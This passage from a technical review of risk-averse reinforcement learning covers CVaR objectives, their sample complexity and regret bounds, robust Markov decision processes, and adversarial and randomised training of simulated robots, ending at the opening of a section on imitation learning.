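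Moghimi and Ku combine pessimism with a static measure. One of their methods imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/λ), where A is the action's risk-adjusted advantage over the policy's average action. A large λ makes all the weights nearly equal, so the agent just copies the data. Another, based on the offline algorithm TD3BC, improves the risk-adjusted value while pulling each action towards the recorded one.

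This pessimism addresses model uncertainty, whereas CVaR addresses randomness in outcomes, and the two can conflict. If every recorded trip took the short route, caution about unfamiliar actions would keep the robot off the long route, even though it never crashes there.

The offline results are less favourable than the online ones. The table again gives the mean and then the CVaR.

| Task | TD3BC, static mean-CVaR | TD3BC, risk-neutral | CODAC | ORAAC |
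|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 76 / 44 | 72 / 37 | 49 / 11 | 35 / 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 53 / 39 | 53 / 43 | 27 / 14 | 52 / 19 |
| Hopper | 54 / 43 | 68 / 57 | 38 / 26 | 37 / 27 |
| Walker2D | 89 / 82 | 86 / 70 | 6 / 3 | 26 / 6 |

The static method beat both older risk-averse methods in all four tasks, but the risk-neutral version of the same algorithm had a higher CVaR in two of them. In Hopper, implicit Q-learning, also risk-neutral, did best with a CVaR of 67. On HIV treatment, CQL reached a CVaR of 35, three times that of CODAC, which adds risk aversion to CQL. Moghimi and Ku suggest that combining CQL's conservatism with risk aversion may have kept CODAC from reaching states with high rewards.

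Their portfolio experiment shows how the dataset limits what the agent can learn. The agent divides money between American shares, gold and cash, using prices from 2005 to 2024, with the last fifth of the period held back for testing. The dataset came from training an agent that maximised its average return. On the test period, the risk-neutral offline policy had a mean of 100 and a CVaR at α = 0.2 of 1. Optimising CVaR alone lowered the mean to 87 and raised the CVaR to 33, but with a standard deviation of 41 across seeds.

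A rule that splits the money equally between the three assets did better on both measures without any learning, with a mean of 89 and a CVaR of 41. Its largest fall from a peak was 3.6 percent, compared with about 24 percent for the policy that optimised CVaR alone. Moghimi and Ku explain that the agent that produced the data traded aggressively and hardly ever diversified in this way, so a learner that had to stay close to the data could not find the equal split.

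## How much more data does learning about the tail require?

Twenty recorded trips are too few to judge a route that crashes on one trip in twenty. The number needed depends on α, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula gives that number for a single fixed policy. A learner that must choose among policies needs more data.

### Estimating the CVaR of one policy

Scale the returns so that they lie between 0 and 1, and run the policy N times. If v is the VaR, then

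CVaR = v − (1/α) × E[(v − G)₊].

The shortfall (v − G)₊ is positive with probability at most α and never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most α. The average of N independent shortfalls therefore has a standard deviation of at most √(α/N). The formula divides this average by α, so the standard deviation of the CVaR estimate is at most

(1/α) × √(α/N) = 1/√(αN).

At α = 1 this is the usual 1/√N rate for the mean. Reaching the same error bound at a smaller α takes 1/α times as many trajectories, or 20 times as many at α = 0.05.

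This calculation treats v as known, whereas in practice the same sample has to supply it. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove that the estimate still concentrates around the true CVaR for any bounded return, including returns with only a few possible values. Their analysis uses Bernstein's inequality, which for a known threshold keeps the error, with probability 1 − δ, below

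√(2 log(4/δ)/(αN)) + log(4/δ)/(αN).

For 95 percent confidence and an error of a tenth of the full range, this works out at about 960 trajectories for the mean and 19,000 for CVaR at α = 0.05.

Estimating the threshold also makes the CVaR estimate too high on average, because the estimated threshold is the one that maximises the CVaR estimate on that sample. For the delivery robot's short route at α = 0.1, the mean of the lowest two returns in a batch of 20 averages −17.2 over many batches, while the true CVaR is −20.

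The factor 1/α compares two worst-case bounds, and the real gap on a given task can be wider. On the short route, the estimated mean is 10 − 60p̂, where p̂ is the share of crashes in the sample. As long as p̂ is below α, the estimated CVaR is 10 − 60p̂/α. At α = 0.1, an error in p̂ shifts the estimated CVaR ten times as far as the estimated mean, so the CVaR needs 100 times as many trips for the same accuracy. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to 5 points takes about 7 trips for the mean and 684 for the CVaR.

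If returns have no known limits, a guarantee needs some other assumption about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives bounds for light tails, such as those that fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives bounds for unbounded losses in which the number of samples needed grows as 1/α², as it does on the short route.

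### Regret

A learner also has to decide which policies to try, and it pays for the bad ones. Regret adds up that cost over K episodes:

Regret = sum over k of (best CVaR − CVaR of the policy used in episode k).

Regret depends on the policy, not on the episode's outcome. Each time the robot takes the short route instead of the long one, it adds 6 − (−20) = 26 to the regret, whether or not it crashes.

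Low regret also yields a good final policy. If the learner draws one of its K policies at random and keeps it, the expected gap to the best CVaR is the regret divided by K. The learner must draw only once, because redrawing before every trajectory produces a mixture of the policies, and the mixture's CVaR can be lower than the policies' average CVaR.

### Bounds for static CVaR

Wang and colleagues start with a problem that has a single decision per episode and A actions, each of which returns 0 or 1. If one action returns 0 with probability α and another does so with probability α − ε, their CVaRs are 0 and ε/α. Telling the two apart takes on the order of α/ε² trials, or 1/(αΔ²) in terms of the CVaR gap Δ = ε/α. At α = 0.05, for example, actions that return 0 with probabilities of 5 percent and 4 percent differ by 0.2 in CVaR, and the learner needs roughly 500 trials to distinguish them.

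From this they derive a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm. For α below one half, some problem of this kind forces an expected regret of at least

(1/(24e)) × √((A − 1)K/α).

The theorem requires K to be at least √((A − 1)/(8α)), but the square root is probably a mistake. With a million actions and α = 0.01, this condition would allow K = 3,536. The lower bound on regret would then be about 9,100, which is impossible because regret cannot exceed K when returns lie between 0 and 1.

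The bound extends to problems with many steps. If the states form a tree with rewards only at the end, each path through the tree acts like one action, and the regret is at least of order √(SAK/α), where S is the number of states.

For the upper bounds, Wang and colleagues analyse an algorithm they call CVaR-UCBVI, which adds the remaining target to the state, as Bäuerle and Ott do. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following.

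1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts so far. The algorithm assumes that it knows the reward distributions.
2. Work backwards to compute the expected shortfall for every state, target and action, and subtract a bonus that is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried.
3. Pick the starting target with the best score, then run the policy that minimises the reduced shortfall.

The bonus makes untested actions look safer than the data show, so the agent tries them. Low CVaR regret, which Wang and colleagues describe as a guarantee of safe exploration, limits the total loss from failures and near-failures but does not prevent the agent from trying something dangerous.

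The bonus can be either Hoeffding, which depends only on the number of visits, or Bernstein, which also uses the estimated variance. The table gives the term that dominates as K grows, omitting constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps per episode, and total returns lie between 0 and 1.

| Result | Returns it covers | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, any algorithm | 0 or 1 | √(SAK/α) |
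| Hoeffding bonus | Any | √(SAHK)/α |
| Bernstein bonus | Any | √(SAK)/α |
| Bernstein bonus | Continuous, density at least p_min | √(SAK/α) |

Without the density condition, the Bernstein bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(1/α). At α = 0.05, that is a factor of about 4.5 in regret, or 20 in the number of episodes.

The gap comes from the variance of the shortfall. At the true VaR this variance is at most α, as in the estimation problem. But the algorithm uses an estimated target, and if that target is well above the VaR, the shortfall may be positive with probability much greater than α. For general returns, Wang and colleagues therefore bound the variance only by 1. The density condition forces the estimated target to be close to the VaR, which restores the bound of order α. The condition is strong because it requires every policy to have a continuous return whose density is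 bounded away from zero over its range. The delivery robot violates it, and so do the 0-or-1 problems used to prove the lower bound, so the matching upper and lower bounds did not strictly cover the same problems.

Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, a preprint, removes the condition without changing the algorithm. The proof needs no estimate of the VaR. A target of 0 always scores 0, since rewards are never negative and no return falls short of 0. The algorithm picks the target y with the highest score, so

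y − (estimated shortfall)/α ≥ 0,

and the estimated shortfall is at most αy, which is at most α. The true expected shortfall can exceed this only by the estimation error, which shrinks with experience. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the variance is also about α. The leading term is then √(SAK/α) for all bounded returns, in line with the lower bound.

The remaining terms still grow as 1/α, and the leading term overtakes them only when K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α, approximately. For a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, the larger threshold is about 6.4 billion episodes. With Chen's constants and 95 percent confidence, the full bound drops below K, the largest regret possible, only after about eight trillion episodes. The theorem shows how the difficulty scales with α but doesn't predict how long training will take.

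### Nested CVaR and entropic risk

Under nested CVaR, the required data can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound on regret that, up to a logarithm, is of order

min(1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1))) × HS√(KHA)/α,

where w is the smallest probability with which any policy that can reach a state at a given step actually does so. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1 at each step.

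The first factor arises because the adversary can multiply probabilities by 1/α at every transition. A state may therefore count as if it came up in every episode, even though the agent sees it only once in a thousand. At α = 0.1 and H = 4, the factor can reach √1000, or about 32, which means the agent needs 1,000 times as many episodes. The factor stays at 10 or below if every reachable state has at least a 1 percent chance of being visited. Du and colleagues find the same dependence on rare states in their lower bound, so a better algorithm cannot remove it.

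The picture changes if the learner does not have to wait. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a bound for discounted nested CVaR of order

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶α²)

samples for a policy within ε of the best. This is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps. It contains no term for hard-to-reach states, which is possible only if the learner can draw transitions from any state it likes, as in a suitable simulator.

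The corresponding bound for entropic risk contains the factor (exp(θ/(1 − γ)) − 1)². With θ = 0.1, the factor is about 41 at γ = 0.95 and about 485 million at γ = 0.99.

The exponential arises because even very rare failures can noticeably change the entropic value. Suppose a policy returns 10 unless a failure reduces the return to 0, and let θ = 1. Without failures, the entropic value is 10. A failure probability of exp(−10), or one in 22,000, doubles the average of exp(−G) and lowers the value to about 9.3. If the normal return is 20, a failure probability of one in 485 million lowers the value by the same amount. To estimate the value to within half a point, a learner must therefore detect failures whose probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

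A failure with probability p changes static CVaR by at most p/α times the range of returns, so failures have little effect on it when p is much smaller than α. For the entropic measure, the problem also disappears when θ times the range of returns is small, but then the agent is close to risk-neutral.

As α goes to 0, nested CVaR becomes the lowest possible total reward. Du and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose total regret stays below a fixed limit however many episodes it runs. The agent only needs to learn which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. But Du and colleagues could not say when the agent should stop and declare its policy the best one, because no confidence interval applies to a minimum, and the agent cannot rule out a transition just because it has not seen it.

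### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as maintaining a machine or managing a stock of goods, have no final step, so there is no total return to rank. Two recent lines of work replace it with different long-run objectives. Their proofs show that the estimates eventually settle (converge), but not how quickly.

In *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, Wang and Delage (2025) apply a nested risk measure and divide the accumulated risk by the number of steps. When the transition probabilities are known, they use relative value iteration, which subtracts a reference value after each update so that the values don't grow without limit. They prove that this method converges to the best policy for a broad class of risk measures.

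Learning from samples is harder because Q-learning normally averages targets that each come from a single observed transition. The risk of a single outcome is just that outcome, so averaging these targets gives the plain mean. Wang and Delage correct this with multi-level Monte Carlo. For each state and action, their algorithm draws a random, occasionally very large number of next states. It compares the risk computed from all of them with the average of the risks computed from each half, and uses the difference to cancel the bias.

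They prove that this version also converges to the best policy, but three restrictions limit the result:

- The learner must be able to repeat the same action in the same state many times, which usually means a simulator.
- One state must be reachable in a single step from everywhere, and the risk measure must give every outcome some weight. Plain CVaR fails this condition, but the mean-CVaR objective meets it.
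- The proof covers only settings in which the average number of samples per update is infinite. In one experiment, Wang and Delage used a setting that averages six, and it still converged.

A simpler algorithm learns from one transition at a time and works for another family of risk measures, which includes the entropic risk measure. It converged faster in tests on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, but nobody has proved that it always converges.

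*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the cost in a single period once the system has settled down. At α = 0.1, this is the average cost of the worst tenth of periods. The measure is the same whether those periods are scattered or consecutive, so it would not reflect a run of moderate losses that adds up to a disaster.

Their algorithm updates a quantile, a Q-function and a policy along one continuous run. The quantile adapts quickly and the policy slowly, while the Q-function estimates the long-run cost of each action given the current quantile. They prove that the quantile and the Q-function track the correct values as the policy changes. They prove only that the policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to that optimum late enough in the run. The proof also requires the system to spend more than half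 its time in the same state under every policy. Their machine-replacement experiment violates this requirement, because the system spends at most 49.6 percent of its time in any one state under the policy that always replaces the machine.

Wang, Cao and colleagues made 30 runs of a million steps each on a problem with two states and two actions, built to satisfy all the conditions. Every run identified the best action in both states. Always taking those actions gives a CVaR cost of 0.73, but the policies in use at the end of the runs averaged 0.81 because they were still exploring.

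Rojas and Lee's method in *Burning RED* (2024) optimises the same kind of one-period CVaR. Wang, Cao and colleagues report that the proof that it reaches the best CVaR overall assumes the learner keeps updating all state-action pairs at comparable rates. A learner that gradually stops exploring does not meet this condition. In Wang, Cao and colleagues' own experiments, their method came closer to the best CVaR than Rojas and Lee's did.

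### Failures that are missing from the data

Suppose a policy completes 1,000 trajectories without a disaster. A disaster with probability 0.003 would be absent from such a sample about 5 percent of the time, so the data can rule out only probabilities above about 0.003 with 95 percent confidence. For N trajectories, this limit is about 3/N. If a disaster with probability 0.003 reduces an otherwise constant return by D, it lowers CVaR by 0.003D/α, or 0.3D at α = 0.01. The second term of Bernstein's inequality, which shrinks as 1/(αN), accounts for such unseen events, but only because the returns have a known lower limit.

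Extreme value theory replaces the known limit with an assumption about the shape of the tail. One chooses a low return u, such as the level that 5 percent of trajectories fall below, and records how far below it each of them lands, Z = u − G. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s that, for a wide class of distributions, Z approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as u moves further into the tail:

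P(Z > z) ≈ (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The number σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a worst possible return. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−z/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and if ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite.

After fitting σ and ξ to the recorded values of Z, one can calculate the CVaR at levels beyond the data. If a fraction p of trajectories falls below u and α is smaller than p, then

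z = (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1) and CVaR = u − (z + σ)/(1 − ξ),

where u − z is the VaR. At ξ = 0, z is σ × log(p/α).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 trajectories fall below u, and the fit gives σ = 10 and ξ = 0. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.0001 is then 72 points below u, even though 1,000 trajectories include on average only 0.1 from that tail. But with 50 values, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14. Varying ξ by up to two standard errors in either direction, with σ fixed, puts the CVaR anywhere from 31 to 247 points below u. A higher u would provide more values, but the Pareto formula might not hold that close to the centre of the distribution.

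This range still assumes that extreme failures continue the pattern of moderate ones. Suppose traffic makes the delivery robot's returns vary a little, and the sample contains no crash. The lowest returns then all come from slow trips, so the fitted tail describes even slower trips. The fitted ξ may even be negative, which would imply a worst possible return far above −50. A good fit to the recorded tail is therefore not evidence against a failure with a different cause, such as a crash.

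The method also assumes that all trajectories come from the same distribution, but a learner changes its policy after every batch. With 20 trajectories per batch, an average of only one return falls in the worst 5 percent, far too few to fit a curve. Extreme value methods are therefore better suited to auditing a finished policy than to training one.

### From small tables to neural networks

The regret bounds grow with the number of states. They are useless for a robot that sees through a camera, because there are far more possible images than episodes it could run. Wang, Kallus and Sun expect their techniques to extend to problems whose transitions are linear in known features. They consider richer models a challenge, because the algorithm relies on estimates that are optimistic at every state, and a nonlinear function fitted to data may not be optimistic everywhere.

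*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* covers continuous states. Under smoothness conditions, its bound for evaluating a given policy with a static risk measure grows with the fourth power of the number of steps and in proportion to the dimension of the state. The bound does not show that a neural network will find a good policy.

The evidence that risk-averse neural networks learn faster with one method than another comes from experiments, usually with five to ten random seeds on a few simulated tasks. These results don't predict how fast either method would learn on a new task.

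Once a network's weights stop changing, it is one fixed policy and can be tested like a tabular one. The 1/√(αN) bound then applies, provided that the test trajectories are new and independent, the returns are bounded, and the test conditions match those in use. If a developer trains ten networks and keeps the one with the best estimated CVaR, the choice favours networks whose test runs happened to contain few failures, so the chosen network needs to be tested again on new trajectories.

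## How does planning for the worst case relate to risk aversion?

Worst-case planning is meant for cases where the environment may differ from the one the policy was trained or tested in, or where nobody trusts the probabilities. It shares most of its mathematics with CVaR, although the two seem like competing approaches.

### Counting every possible outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the minimax criterion, which judges a policy by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. The name refers to minimising the maximum cost. When outcomes are measured as returns, the agent maximises the lowest possible return, which is the limit of CVaR as α goes to 0.

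Heger gave dynamic programming algorithms for this criterion and a matching version of Q-learning, Q̂-learning. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes its update for rewards as

Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

The estimate has to start high because it can only fall. Whenever an action turns out worse than ever before, the estimate drops to the new low and stays there.

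Suppose the delivery robot's long route also has a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, and staying in the depot returns 0. Both routes can now end at −50, so the minimax robot never leaves the depot. If it has to deliver, it is indifferent between the routes, although the short one crashes 50 million times as often. This added crash risk lowers the long route's CVaR at α = 0.1 by less than a millionth of a point. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the worst-case criterion as "typically too restrictive".

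A robot that learns by Q̂-learning may still behave sensibly for a while. After a thousand trips on each route, it will almost certainly have crashed on the short one and not on the long one, so it will prefer the long one. But after its first crash on the long route, it would stay at the depot for good, and a single faulty sensor reading could have the same effect.

### Robust Markov decision processes

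A milder approach limits what can go wrong. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of plausible transition models, and the agent maximises its average return under the worst model in the set. Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published dynamic programming methods for such problems in 2005. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of { r + γ × Σ p(s′)V(s′) },

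where P(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions over the next state s′ after action a in state s. If the designer knows only that the short route's crash probability lies between 2 and 8 percent, its worst average return is 10 − 60 × 0.08 = 5.2, and the robot takes the long route for a certain 6. If the upper limit were 6 percent, the worst average would be 6.4 and the robot would take the short route.

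The equation assumes that an adversary picks p separately for each state and action, so its choice for one pair doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Researchers call a set of possible p with this property rectangular. The property makes planning tractable because the agent can work backwards and solve one small minimisation at a time.

A rectangular set can also make the agent too pessimistic. Suppose a robot can either cross two bridges or take a detour around both. It loses 10 points for each icy bridge it crosses and 15 for the detour. The forecast is that at most one bridge will freeze, so the robot would lose at most 10 on the bridges and should cross them. But a rectangular set can't encode "at most one", so it also allows both bridges to freeze. Planning for that loss of 20, the robot takes the detour.

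Without rectangularity, the worst choice at the first bridge depends on what the adversary will do at the second. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, note that such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can solve all large instances in reasonable time. They cite an exception, found by Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu in 2012, where the adversary can change only a limited number of parameters along a trajectory. In the bridge example, the robot would only have to record in its state whether it has already met ice.

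Takayuki Osogami showed in 2012 that optimising a nested coherent risk measure is equivalent to solving a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. For nested CVaR, the set P(s, a) contains every distribution that multiplies the original transition probabilities by at most 1/α. The adversary can therefore make every coin fail, which is why nested CVaR values 100 fair coins at 0. Under Heger's criterion, P(s, a) contains every distribution over the possible next states.

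### CVaR as a budget for the adversary

Chow and colleagues prove that static CVaR at α equals the lowest average return that a weaker adversary can cause. At each step, this adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors of its choice. The new probabilities must sum to 1, and the product of the factors along any trajectory must not exceed 1/α.

With α = 0.1, the adversary can use a factor of 10 once, about 3.16 twice, or about 1.023 at each of 100 steps. The risk level in the earlier dynamic programming method is the reciprocal of the remaining budget.

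The proof uses the reweighting form of CVaR. A trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary's factors multiply into one weight w for the whole trajectory. This weight lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1, as the reweighting form requires. The adversary can also build any such w one step at a time. The factor for each step is the average of w over the trajectories still possible after that step, divided by its average over the trajectories possible before it.

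If the robot takes the short route twice in one trajectory, it makes the second trip even if it crashes on the first. At α = 0.05, the adversary has a budget of 20. It can use all of this on the first trip, raising the crash probability from 0.05 to 1. The second trip then keeps its usual average of 7, so the CVaR is −50 + 7 = −43. Under nested CVaR, the adversary gets a new budget of 20 for the second trip and can make the robot crash again. The value is then −100, the return from two crashes, which happen in one trajectory out of 400.

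Chow and colleagues write each factor as a function of only the current and next state, but in general it must also depend on the history. Suppose three fair coins each pay 0 or 1. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes are those that total 0 or 1. If the second coin pays 0, the adversary must make the third pay 0 when the first paid 1, but leave it fair when the first paid 0.

The equivalence holds for any fixed policy. It doesn't depend on the same paper's value iteration method, which Hau and colleagues showed can choose the wrong policy.

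### What CVaR protects against when the simulator is wrong

CVaR accounts for randomness in outcomes, while a robust Markov decision process usually accounts for uncertainty about the model, which includes uncertainty about the reward or what an expert was trying to achieve. The equivalence between CVaR and worst-case planning links the two, because a policy's CVaR in a simulator is a lower bound on its average return in any real environment that makes no trajectory more than 1/α times as likely as the simulator does.

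For the short route at α = 0.1, this covers real crash rates of up to 50 percent, ten times the simulated 5 percent. But if the simulator contains no crashes, the short route has a CVaR of 10 at every α. Godbout and Durand point out that the factors affect only events with nonzero probability. Lowering α therefore gives no protection against a failure the simulator cannot produce.

Small errors that recur at every step can also exceed the budget. Suppose a skid is 10 percent more likely on the real road than in the simulator. A run of 25 skids in a row is then about 10.8 times as likely, which exceeds the budget of 10 at α = 0.1. A rectangular set that allows a factor of 1.1 at every step would cover this error however long the task lasts. The rectangular set is therefore a better model of a simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere, while the budgeted adversary is a better model of a few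 unlucky events.

The bound also covers only the real average. An owner who wants a high CVaR in the real environment needs a larger budget, because the factors for model error and bad luck multiply. If reality can make trajectories up to κ times as likely as the simulator does, a policy's lowest possible real CVaR at α equals its simulated CVaR at α/κ. For example, if the short route's real crash rate could be 10 percent instead of the simulated 5, its real CVaR at α = 0.1 could be −50, the same as its simulated CVaR at α = 0.05. If reality can also include transitions that never occur in the simulator, the problem doesn't reduce to using a smaller α. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) also combines robustness with CVaR.

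Chow and colleagues tested how a CVaR policy performs when the map used for planning is inaccurate. Their agent crosses a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move carries a penalty of 1, hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 40 and ends the run, and 5 percent of moves go in a random direction. Using the original map, they planned a risk-neutral policy, which minimises the average total penalty, and a CVaR policy with α = 0.11. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times across 20 altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. On successful runs, the average total penalty was 18.9 for the CVaR policy and 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy.

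The equivalence does not explain this result, because a moved obstacle makes a crash certain in a cell that was free on the original map, and multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero. A more likely explanation is that the CVaR policy kept its distance from obstacles because of the random moves, and this margin happened to be wide enough for the map errors too. A risk-averse policy can therefore be more robust than the theorem guarantees, but only if the unmodelled danger lies close to a modelled one.

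### Training on the worst simulated models

An error in friction or mass is the same at every step of a trajectory, so neither kind of adversary describes it well. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) instead draws these physical parameters at random and holds them fixed for the whole trajectory. It maximises the average return over the worst fraction α of simulated models, which is a CVaR over model uncertainty.

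For each update, the algorithm draws 240 models, runs one trajectory in each and keeps the fraction α of trajectories with the lowest returns. It then applies an ordinary policy-gradient step to those using TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that also limits the size of each update. Using a small α from the start made learning unstable, so the algorithm begins with α = 1, as Greenberg and colleagues later did in CeSoR.

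The algorithm does not quite match the objective, because with only one trajectory per model it can't separate a bad model from bad luck. If every simulated model had the short route's 5 percent crash rate, every model's average return would be 7, and so would the average over the worst tenth of models. But the algorithm would still train on the worst tenth of trajectories, which include the crashes and average −20. It optimises the CVaR of the return over both uncertainty about the model and chance within each model, which may be what an owner wants anyway.

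In the main test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop while its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied. Rajeswaran and colleagues then measured returns over a grid of these parameters.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| Many models, α = 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
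| Many models, α = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Many models, α = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Many models, α = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Many models, α = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Most of the improvement in the mean came simply from training on many models. Concentrating on the worst tenth (α = 0.1) then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5 percent. Reducing α to 0.05 lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely raised the 5th percentile. Setting α to 0.5 gave worse results than optimising the plain average on every measure in the table.

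The policy also handled some errors outside its training distribution. When all the training models had the same torso mass, the robot could still hop with a broad range of other masses, though the range was narrower than when mass varied in training.

This is uncertainty about the model, so data from the target environment can reduce it. Rajeswaran and colleagues recorded trajectories in a target environment, itself a simulation, and shifted the distribution towards the models that best explained them. The true mass and friction were far from the initial guess, but 11 target trajectories were enough to learn a good policy. They estimate that TRPO would need more than 20,000 to learn from scratch in the target environment. The comparison doesn't count the trajectories simulated with models from the distribution, which are assumed to be easy to generate.

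EPOpt did less well in a later paper, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which added it to PPO and to A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm. Both algorithms generalised better to changed conditions without EPOpt. The hopping results used TRPO, so this finding doesn't contradict them, but it shows that EPOpt's benefit does not always carry over to other algorithms and tasks.

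### Training against a learned adversary

EPOpt requires a designer to list what may differ between the simulator and reality. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaces the list with a second neural network, the adversary, that pushes the robot off balance. These pushes can stand in for differences in physics. High friction, for example, acts much like a force against the direction of motion. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy.

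Pinto and colleagues motivate the method with CVaR, since the adversary steers the robot towards its worst trajectories. The limit on the adversary's force acts like α, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a smaller α, but this is only an analogy because no formula converts a force limit into a fraction of outcomes. The adversary can also use its full force at every step, like the adversary in a rectangular set, and it can cause trajectories that never occur without it. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and, in the extreme case, prevents the robot from doing the task at all.

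"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trained 50 policies per task with TRPO, with and without an adversary. When mass or friction changed after training, the adversarially trained policies kept more of their performance. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the best ordinary one in HalfCheetah (5444 against 5093) and Walker2D (5854 against 5418), but slightly lower in Hopper and Swimmer. Ordinary training had therefore not found the best risk-neutral policy in HalfCheetah or Walker2D.

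Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, criticise using a single adversary. They imagine a robot walking east while the adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there, and it may fall when the wind stops or turns. A standard adversary network can't represent a persistent wind that may come from either side. Making its force more random doesn't help, because the gusts then cancel out on average.

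They found this kind of overfitting in their experiments. Robots did well against the adversary they had trained with but badly against adversaries from runs with different random seeds. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train several adversaries at once and draw one at random for each trajectory. Robots trained against three adversaries were generally robust to adversaries from other runs.

They also compared these methods with domain randomisation, which draws mass and friction at random and maximises the average return. All methods used PPO and ten seeds. Each cell below gives the average reward on a validation set with altered mass and friction, then on a held-out test set with friction altered in individual body parts.

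| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1182 / 472 | 5659 / 5592 | 6336 / 2908 |
| One adversary | 1094 / 913 | 5593 / 5664 | 6349 / 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 2039 / 1598 | 5912 / 6046 | 6432 / 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 2021 / 1565 | 6323 / 6406 | 6438 / 3203 |
| Domain randomisation | 2662 / 1636 | 3864 / 3656 | 6743 / 3613 |

A single adversary nearly doubled the held-out score in Hopper, but it slightly lowered the validation score in two of the three tasks. Using several adversaries helped clearly in Hopper, moderately in HalfCheetah and hardly at all in Ant. These scores are averages over altered environments, so they don't show how the policies did in the worst of them.

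Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues got better results from a single adversary because they had chosen by hand where it could push. In the later experiments, the adversary instead added its own action to the robot's, a setup that Chen Tessler, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor proposed in 2019. Such an adversary can't imitate every change in mass or friction. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) continues the work on robustness to altered actions.

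Domain randomisation had an advantage on the validation set because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction. It came first there in Hopper and Ant but last in HalfCheetah, where its policy did well at low friction and badly elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this partly to the objective, since good results in some conditions can offset bad results in others in an average, and they mention EPOpt's use of CVaR as a remedy. But the policy also had a much lower average over its own training range than a policy trained without randomisation. Maximising the average can't favour such a policy, so the failure must come mainly from the optimisation. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, domain randomisation was the most robust method in HalfCheetah, even though it still maximised the plain average.

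## Can a policy learned from demonstrations avoid rare failures?

All the methods described so far need a reward, but imitation learning is for tasks where a reward is hard to write down. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a strict version of the problem in which the learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories, cannot ask the expert for more and receives no reward. The learner therefore has to avoid rare failures without any signal that marks them as failures.

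### Copying one action at a time

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning. Each training example pairs a state with the action the expert took there, and training usually maximises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions. The method needs neither a simulator nor trial runs.

The main weakness of behavioural cloning is compounding error. The policy has only learned what to do in states the expert visited, so one mistake can take it to an unfamiliar state where further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a cloned policy goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers. In a run of 100 steps, it spends about 5 steps off course on average. In a run of 200 steps, it spends about 19, because a longer run gives it more chances to go wrong and leaves more steps after it does.

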